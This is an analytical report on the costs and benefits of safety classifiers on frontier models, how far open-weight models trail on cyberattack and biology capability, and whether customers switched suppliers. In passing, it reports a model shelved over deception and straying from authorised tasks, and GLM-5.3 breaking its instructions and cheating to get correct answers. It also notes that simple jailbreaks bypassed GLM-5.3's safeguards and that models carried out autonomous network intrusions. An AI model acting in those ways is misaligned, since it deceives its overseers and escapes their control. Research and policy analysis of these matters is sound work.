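Other evaluators ran their tests but could not isolate Fable 5's performance. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used index of model performance, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks and published a score that blended the two models. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5's safeguards interfered with about 35% of tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch between models in a separate log rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

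Fable 5 still came first on the Artificial Analysis index, but on Agents' Last Exam it passed 22.0% of all tasks with fallbacks included, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. A developer that restricts its model can therefore lose some of the independent evidence that the model is worth its price.

Customers can also be charged for requests that safeguards block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the company charges for requests stopped before any answer appears by its classifiers for biology, frontier development and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). The charge makes it more expensive to attack the safeguards by trial and error, and Anthropic says false positives are rarest in these categories. It doesn't charge for requests that its cyber classifiers stop at the same point.

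The classifiers on these models also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

### Staff and delay

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. After the suspension, it began setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new jailbreaks. Those people could otherwise have been improving the product, and losing that work may hurt the company more than paying their salaries.

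Anthropic accepted so many false positives largely to avoid a longer delay. It estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have held back Fable 5 by "weeks or months". Fable 5 was the newest model of its class for only about three months before its successor, Fable 5.1, appeared in September, so two more months of delay would have used up most of that time. Blocking nearly all of biology for two months was probably better for Anthropic than delaying the release, though not for biologists.

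OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a delay without such a compromise. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not because it had crossed a threshold for misuse. The *Wall Street Journal* reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks, which a classifier that blocks dangerous questions from users would not have fixed.

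OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision left it without a new top model for about a month. The commercial cost of such a gap depends on what competitors release in the meantime, which a company can't know when it decides to wait.

### How far the costs fall

The extra computing that classifiers need was once a serious objection to them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first generation, from 2025, which cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But these classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to serve the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Most customers would never notice the safeguard, yet a developer spending $100 million a year on computing to serve its model would pay about $24 million more.

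The next generation needs only about 1% more computing, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, or about $1 million on the same bill. The researchers got there in steps, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* measures against the previous generation:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
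| One classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with the second checking only suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Checking whole conversations halved the refusals but used 50% more compute. Most of the compute savings came from running the heavier check only when a lighter one had found something suspicious. The final version was also the hardest of the four to break.

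Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber classifiers on this design. These classifiers cover a much wider range of requests, so the probe probably sends more traffic to the second stage, and the extra computing may exceed 1%. Even so, the extra computing is unlikely to be a major burden compared with blocked work or a month's delay.

The wider range also explains most of the gap between a system that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and one that interrupted up to 5% of sessions, even allowing for the different units. Anthropic's earlier classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, while Fable 5's at launch covered most of biology and chemistry and a large part of security work. Better engineering makes a classifier cheaper to run and more accurate, but the number of customers it interrupts depends mainly on how much the developer decides to block.

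As models become more capable, developers may decide to block more. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic had nevertheless chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had stronger cyber abilities, and its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Safeguards on the cheaper Opus models have also expanded. Opus 5 had no fallback for biology questions, but Opus 5.5 is better at biology and has classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

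Some of the cost of safeguards will remain even if the system interprets every request perfectly, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may use the same words to ask how to grow the same virus. Telling them apart requires a trusted access program that verifies who users are.

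## How close the unrestricted alternatives are

Turning away a vaccine researcher or a security tester makes the public safer only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had a model almost as capable as Claude Mythos Preview within a month, but OpenAI restricts its models too. Open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, have been roughly four to seven months behind. In biology, leading open-weight models refuse less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models, though it is harder to tell how much real help they give.

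### Closed rivals

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote that OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind. By the end of the month the two companies were almost level on a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model before Mythos Preview had completed it.

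Both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic intends the classifiers on Fable 5, which is open to everyone, to block requests that would help attackers far more than defenders, such as requests to write ransomware, sabotage a water supply or evade antivirus software.

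Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the safeguards on leading US models blocked requests from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, while the company was investigating a breach of its own systems. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't set exactly the same limits on security work. In June, OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A security firm whose work Fable 5 keeps interrupting might prefer OpenAI's model. But a criminal who wants to stay anonymous gains much less from the change if he has to register first.

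OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict answers to sensitive biology questions. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GPT-5.5 and several Claude Opus models, tested with their public safeguards on, answered far fewer of these questions than GLM-5.2 did. The test included no closed models from other companies, so it doesn't show how much Google DeepMind's or xAI's safeguards block. Anthropic therefore can't assume that every closed rival is as strict as OpenAI.

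### Open-weight models and cyberattacks

AISI estimates how far an open-weight model trails the frontier by finding a closed model it matches and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compared models on 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier.

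Short tasks don't show whether a model can keep an attack going, so AISI also used the 32-step simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

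Together, these results give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid 2025. In a separate study of 291 tasks, Lyptus Research estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

Another test from July seemed to show a much wider gap. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models try to turn each flaw into an exploit and earn marks for each stage they reach, from crashing the software to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which would let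 an attacker take over the target, while the US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest US models in July but fairly close to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was already selling to the public. Earlier that month, CAISI had measured Opus 4.8 at 38% on the same benchmark and Mythos Preview at 57%. Scores from separate runs aren't exactly comparable. GLM-5.2 got 21% in one run and 24% in the other.

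Kimi K3 also did better at attacking networks than at building exploits. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed it in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in.

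Both agencies tested the US models with their classifiers switched off to measure what the models could do at their best. The 76.2% therefore overstates what an ordinary user could get. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, flagged almost every attempt to build an exploit in Anthropic's own test. Kimi K3's safeguards stopped none of the agencies' attempts, so an attacker might have got more from it than from a much stronger model with working classifiers.

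Those classifiers might explain part of the gap. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone distilling Claude by training a model on its answers would collect few examples of how to carry out such attacks. If this is right, restricting a model also slows the progress of the open-weight models that would otherwise undercut the restriction. That would be a considerable benefit of restricting a model unilaterally, but Kimi K3's scores are weak evidence for it, since Moonshot may have put less effort into exploits.

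### From GLM-5.3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. The company also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks, as the journalists Baptista and Chen report.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone modified the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had found much the same problem in GLM-5.2. That model refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose but never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without giving a reason. Z.ai acknowledged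 that it would have no control over modified copies of GLM-5.3.

*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates that GLM-5.3 is about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks involve building exploits, Kimi K3's weakest skill, which may explain why the estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range.

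In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Mythos 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, on three new simulated networks with better security than the old one. Faisal (2026) gives the details in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. The first network belonged to a small company that followed basic security guidance and had antivirus software on every machine. Starting from inside, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. The second attack started outside the network, with one vulnerable website as the only way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 got as far as step 21.

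Neither model broke into the third network, which had no known weaknesses, in 12 attempts each. With so few attempts, one model could still be somewhat better than the other. But Kimi K3.1 Pro never refused, and AISI didn't need to modify it or trick it into helping.

The comparison didn't test exploit building. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore match Mythos 5 at moving through a network but be worse at turning a new flaw into a working exploit. Removing an ability is probably a better safeguard for an open-weight model than adding a classifier that users can leave out, but someone with the weights and enough computing power could try to train the ability back in.

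| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | The best at the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

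AISI counted the last figure from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was closer to five months for anyone who wanted a private copy. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, and counting from Mythos Preview in April would make the lag longer still.

### Biology

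The nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 and placed it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both harmless and dangerous uses.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 gave more detailed answers to sensitive biology questions than the US models did, although it answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did. But CAISI checked only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so a confident mistake could count as help.

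The unrestricted alternatives now do almost as well on ordinary science questions. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, the science test on which Fable 5 had lost many marks because of refusals. Mythos Preview scored 92.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. In June, a student whose questions kept triggering Fable 5's classifiers could have got most of the answers from a free model.

Making a biological weapon requires practical laboratory skill, which none of these exam-style tests measures. They therefore support the claim that rivals offer dangerous help with biology much less strongly than AISI's simulated attacks support the same claim about cyberattacks.

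### Why equal scores don't mean equal products

Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download but hard to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, about as much as 20 Nvidia H200 data-centre chips hold. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, needs about a ninth of that, still far more than a home computer has. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a 2025 analysis found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

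An attacker can rent the hardware instead of buying it, or pay Moonshot to run the model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's service costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. AISI used this service for its tests, and each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, breaking into the first network would cost about $140 on average.

Older open-weight models also cost less to run than the closed models AISI compared them with. In its July tests, a full-length run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it against 70 targets for the cost of one run with Claude.

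Privacy may matter more to criminals than having the best model. A company that runs a model for its customers can watch for suspicious requests and ban accounts, but nobody can monitor a copy on an attacker's own servers. Saxe argues on these grounds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 was a more urgent problem than the stronger Mythos. A bank, by contrast, wants a supplier that will fix problems, and it would have to hire people to maintain an open-weight model that it ran privately.

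The bank would also care more about reliability than a criminal, who can put up with a model that misbehaves in some runs if the next run works. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests the model broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

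Attackers also need skills that AISI's simulations don't test. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. In the first of the December tests, the model started inside the network. A criminal has to get in, avoid notice and find a way to make money from the attack, so an experienced gang would probably gain more from Kimi K3.1 Pro than a beginner would.

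Closed developers' models have since improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the network that defeated both Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in every run they completed. The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed models is smaller for general work. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

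Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) also found a shorter lag for general capabilities than Epoch AI later found for cyber capabilities. If that difference is real, customers of a developer that restricts its model can find a comparable open-weight model sooner than attackers can, which is bad for the developer's revenue but good for the public.

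### What a delay can buy

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, and an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability comes out in June. If the developer's safeguards hold, restricting its model keeps that ability from people who would misuse it for five months at most. If a rival releases a closed model with the same ability and weak safeguards in March, the delay shrinks to two months. After that, the restriction still makes misuse a little less convenient, but a determined attacker can use an alternative model.

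Anthropic planned Project Glasswing, its early access programme for defenders, around such a delay. Its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues had written that models with similar abilities had arrived, citing GLM-5.3. The defenders' head start lasted almost five months if it ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, or about seven months if it ended when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published.

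A government can also shorten the time in which defenders benefit from a delay. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the order that took Fable 5 off the market in June also cut defenders off from Mythos 5 for about two weeks, until the government let Anthropic restore access for roughly 100 vetted US organisations. The cutoff didn't affect attackers, who already had no access.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send out the update, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Defenders who find thousands of flaws therefore need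 to get updates installed before a capable open-weight model comes out.

Organisations can also use the time to secure their networks. In AISI's December tests, following basic security guidance didn't reliably keep Kimi K3.1 Pro out of a network, but having no known weaknesses did. A company that meets that higher standard should be much safer from the open-weight models available now. It will still need stronger defences, because GPT-6 Astra has already broken into the network with no known weaknesses, and AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

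When the delay ends, defenders get the new open-weight models too. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model, which could help volunteers who would not have become Glasswing partners. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

Restriction could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability in June, when Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it no longer had much point. The best open-weight model at the time scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Uren was right that Anthropic's lead wouldn't last, but if developers restrict each new model when it appears, vetted defenders can stay a few months ahead for as long as open-weight developers keep trailing by that much.

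The same few months would probably help less in biology. A software company can send out a fix within days, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than the lags in the table, and nobody can finish a vaccine for a pathogen that a misuser hasn't designed yet.

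## Whether customers switch

Ordinary customers can use open-weight models too, so a developer that restricts its model gives some of them a reason to leave. So far, few of Anthropic's business customers seem to have left over its safeguards. The share of US businesses paying the company rose every month from May to August 2026, which covers Fable 5's launch, its suspension and its return with a stricter classifier. Many companies moved work to cheap Chinese models in those months, but the ones that gave reasons mostly cited price or control over the model. In the clearest case of a customer switching because of safeguards, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when leading US models blocked its investigation of a breach.

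### What a switch requires

A customer switches because of a safeguard only if the safeguard interrupts its work, another model can do the same work without blocking it, and switching is less trouble than putting up with the interruptions. An accountant, for example, may never trigger a classifier. A virologist may trigger one every day but distrust the answers of any model that doesn't block her questions. A bank's security team might have a good alternative and still stay because the bank's lawyers would take six months to approve a new supplier.

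Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, and its classifiers often interrupt 50 of them. If 30 of those could do the blocked work on another model, and 10 decide that switching is worth the effort, the developer loses 1% of its customers. It could lose much more than 1% of its revenue if those 10 are security firms that run the model all day.

Some software teams can switch models easily. The web-hosting company Vercel runs an AI Gateway that sends customers' requests to whichever model they choose, and they can change models with one line of code. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) looks at teams that used more than 10 million tokens (the fragments of text by which usage is measured and priced) in both June and July. Three in five moved at least a quarter of their usage between models from one month to the next. With that much switching, it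 would be hard to notice a few teams leaving a developer over its safeguards.

A customer can switch for only some tasks. A programmer whose debugging request sets off a classifier can send that one job to GLM-5.2 and keep using Claude for everything else. She can also accept the fallback to a weaker Claude model, in which case Anthropic still gets paid. A refusal gives her more reason to set up an account elsewhere, and once she has one, she may move other work there too.

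### Who was paying for Claude

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, tracks how many of its US business customers pay each AI developer. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* covers more than 70,000 businesses and gives the figures for May, the last full month before Fable 5's launch. The June figures come from *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the July figures from *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and the August figures from *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

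| 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |

Anthropic's monthly gain shrank from 2.5 percentage points in May to 0.3 in August. Its safeguards may have contributed, but Ramp found that new AI adoption was slowing in general, and OpenAI hardly grew.

These figures count a business with one Claude subscription the same as a business that spends a million dollars. They would not show it if a company cut its use of Claude in half. Few companies would cancel a subscription because one model was missing for 18 days, so the June figure is a poor measure of how customers responded to the suspension.

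Vercel's gateway data comes closer to measuring use, but it covers software teams whose products call AI models, not people chatting in the Claude or ChatGPT apps. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway, valued at list prices, was 65% in May, 61% in June, when Fable 5 was offline for most of the month, and 65% in July. The June dip may mean little, since Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) describes June's share as in line with April's.

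Open-weight models gained a much larger share of tokens than of spending on Vercel. They handled 11% of tokens in April, 29% in June and 36% in July, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record 62% on 22 August. Their share of spending stayed below 4% until June and reached 8.6% in July. Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in July, and Google accounted for most of the spending that the big US developers lost to other suppliers. If Anthropic's safeguards had driven the shift, Anthropic should have lost the most spending.

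The shift also began too early for Fable 5 to have caused it. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers reach many companies' models through one account. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February. That share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. By mid-July 2026 it had reached a record 58%, according to Fortune (2026).

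OpenRouter's token counts don't represent the whole market because they exclude what customers buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google (Tunguz, 2026, *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*). OpenAI had less than 5% of OpenRouter's tokens in June, although about 40% of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for OpenAI's products.

Token shares can also misrepresent how much revenue has moved. Tunguz, a venture investor, found that the six models handling most of OpenRouter's traffic in August delivered about 77% of the best model's performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. If a company moved $1 million of work from Fable 5 to models at that price, Anthropic would lose $1 million and the new suppliers would gain $25,000. The earlier payoff tables treated one firm's lost revenue as its rival's gain, but a cheap open-weight rival can take far more revenue from a firm than it earns itself.

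*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek earned about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That is little money for a company handling a quarter of Vercel's tokens. The same work would have cost much more on Claude, but customers would probably have gone without a lot of it at Claude's prices.

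Companies that try open-weight models usually keep their existing suppliers. In June, 5.8% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data paid for platforms that offer such models, and 93.2% of this group also paid Anthropic. The group's median spending on AI that month was $248 per employee, about 23 times the figure for a typical AI-buying business. Ramp thinks these businesses are using cheaper models to do more with AI, which fits the figures better than a move away from Claude.

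### Why few businesses used Fable 5

Businesses stayed with Anthropic in July, but most of them didn't use its newest model, Fable 5, much. It made up 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of what they spent on its models.

Ramp blames the price. Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol, and businesses apparently found cheaper models good enough. Safeguards could have contributed, particularly July's stricter cyber classifier. Fallbacks also move some usage from Fable 5 to Opus, but Anthropic said at launch that they occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, which would directly account for only a small part of the difference between 6% and 25%. For safeguards to explain much more of the difference,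 the classifiers would have to have deterred many more customers from trying the model at all.

*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post on the suspension, describes other obstacles to using Fable 5, including a weekly usage cap and a change to credit-based billing soon after the model's return. Teams on Vercel still used it more heavily. In July it grew to 13.2% of all spending on Vercel's gateway, or about a fifth of what customers there spent on Anthropic.

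### The June suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 is the nearest thing to an experiment in what happens when customers can't use a restricted model. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to the model. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched it off for everyone because it didn't want to screen users by nationality. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 the next day.

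In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) predicted that most foreigners who lost access to America's best models would switch to Chinese ones that were good enough and much cheaper.

GLM-5.2's daily token volume on Vercel's gateway rose about fiftyfold between 16 June, when software teams could first connect to it, and the end of the month, when it was the eleventh most used model there. Vercel put the model's price at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, so it would probably have attracted customers even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

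*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) argues that GLM took Anthropic's customers, using these figures from OpenRouter. The last column multiplies Anthropic's share by the total.

| Week in June | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

Anthropic's share fell after the suspension, but part of the drop from its peak was the loss of Fable 5's traffic. In the last week of June, without Fable 5, Anthropic handled about a fifth more tokens than in the week before the launch, but its share was lower because the rest of the market had grown faster.

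The blog post also overstates GLM's rise by describing it as a jump from zero to 6.7% in two weeks. Its own daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. GLM's gain was still large, but the added usage could have moved from any supplier or been new work.

After Fable 5's suspension ended, its daily volume on Vercel returned almost exactly to its previous level. But nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had returned but was coming from different customers.

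That doesn't mean nine in ten of the original teams left. Suppose 1,000 teams used Fable 5 in June. If only 100 of them came back and 900 new teams joined, nine in ten of the July users would be new. The same would be true if all 1,000 came back and 9,000 new teams joined, which is possible because the model was available for only a few days in June but for all of July. To tell the two cases apart, Vercel would have to say how many of the June teams returned.

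The suspension is an imperfect test of how customers respond to safeguards. The government imposed it, so customers could blame Washington instead of Anthropic. It also removed the whole model, even for people whose requests no classifier would have flagged, which should have driven away more customers than a classifier would, at least at first. But customers knew that Anthropic was trying to restore access, whereas a biologist whose work regularly triggers a classifier has no reason to expect it to be removed.

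Customers also had little time to come to depend on Fable 5. Uptake was quick, with 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 in its first four days on Vercel, but few companies can build a product around a new model in four days. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester judged the direct loss to be limited for this reason. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so customers who lost Fable 5 didn't need to leave Anthropic. Anthropic would probably have lost many more customers if it had withdrawn a model that companies had relied on for a year and had no good substitute of its own.

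The suspension did give businesses a reason to keep a second supplier ready. Shen reports that developers and businesses around the world began to reassess their dependence on US technology. A company can respond to that risk by setting up an account with another developer while still using Claude every day. But the second account also makes it easier to leave Claude later, over safeguards or for any other reason.

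### The companies that moved to Chinese models

Reports of Western companies turning to Chinese models most often cite Cursor, Coinbase, Harvey and Thomson Reuters. None has publicly given Anthropic's safeguards as its main reason, and three had begun moving or announced plans to do so before Anthropic released Fable 5.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 model in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the company didn't mention this until Kimi employees noticed. Cursor made the decision at least three months before Fable 5's classifiers appeared, so they can't explain it. Control over the model is a better explanation. Cursor trained Kimi further on a large collection of code and then on simulated programming tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor could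 do this because Moonshot had published the weights, which Anthropic doesn't do with Claude.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, wanted to spend less on AI. In a report from 8 June, the day before Fable 5's launch, chief executive Brian Armstrong said he was holding costs steady by spreading prompts across cheaper models, according to Digital Today. Later that month, *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* reported that the company was trying out GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7 as its engineers' default models.

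Fortune (2026) reports that Coinbase halved its AI spending while using more tokens than ever. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* adds that the company's developers can still choose any model, so those who prefer Claude can keep using it. But most people don't change a default, so Anthropic can lose much of Coinbase's usage while keeping it as a customer.

The savings from such a move depend on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model needs. *Quantitative Analysis* puts GLM-5.2 at about 42,000 tokens for a task, compared with 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. Someone moving from Opus would therefore save about as much as the list prices imply, but someone moving from GPT-5.5 would save much less than those prices imply.

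Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built the model Tenet on top of Kimi K3. Nolan reports that Tenet outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey ranks Tenet first on a set of contract tasks and second on its main legal benchmark. Harvey describes Tenet as a research preview and says the research needs more work before it reaches the product, so this was not yet a switch of supplier. Harvey wanted better results on legal work at a lower cost and a way for law firms to own specialised models. On one document-review task, Harvey's version of GLM-5.2 gave better answers than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost.

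Thomson Reuters moved some work off Claude in August, when it launched its own model, Thomson, and gave it document-review tasks that Claude had handled. Nolan traces the model to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, while the company mentions only an open-source foundation in its announcement. Thomson Reuters (2026) put the cost of training at $40 million and emphasised cheaper operation, full control of the model and the privacy of customers' information. Its legal assistant will still use other companies' models where they work better. The company had announced plans for its own model by December 2025 (Thomson Reuters, 2025).

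Control can't always be separated from safeguards. A law firm might object to Anthropic's rule of storing Fable 5 prompts for 30 days to catch misuse, because the prompts could contain a client's secrets. If the firm moved to a model on its own servers, it would probably give privacy as its reason, even though a safeguard had caused the problem. But the storage rule can't explain plans that Thomson Reuters made six months before Fable 5's launch.

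Stated reasons for switching may also understate the effect of safeguards. A finance director will readily announce that she has halved the company's AI bill, but a security company has less reason to advertise that it changed models because the old one refused to help write exploits, even if its work is legal.

### Security researchers and biologists

Security researchers and biologists are the customers most likely to leave, because Fable 5's classifiers interrupted them far more often than other users. General market figures can't show whether they left. Ramp sorts businesses by state, sector, size and funding, while Vercel sorts requests by uses such as coding agents and education. If a small security firm moved its testing to GLM-5.2, the change would be too small to notice in the totals.

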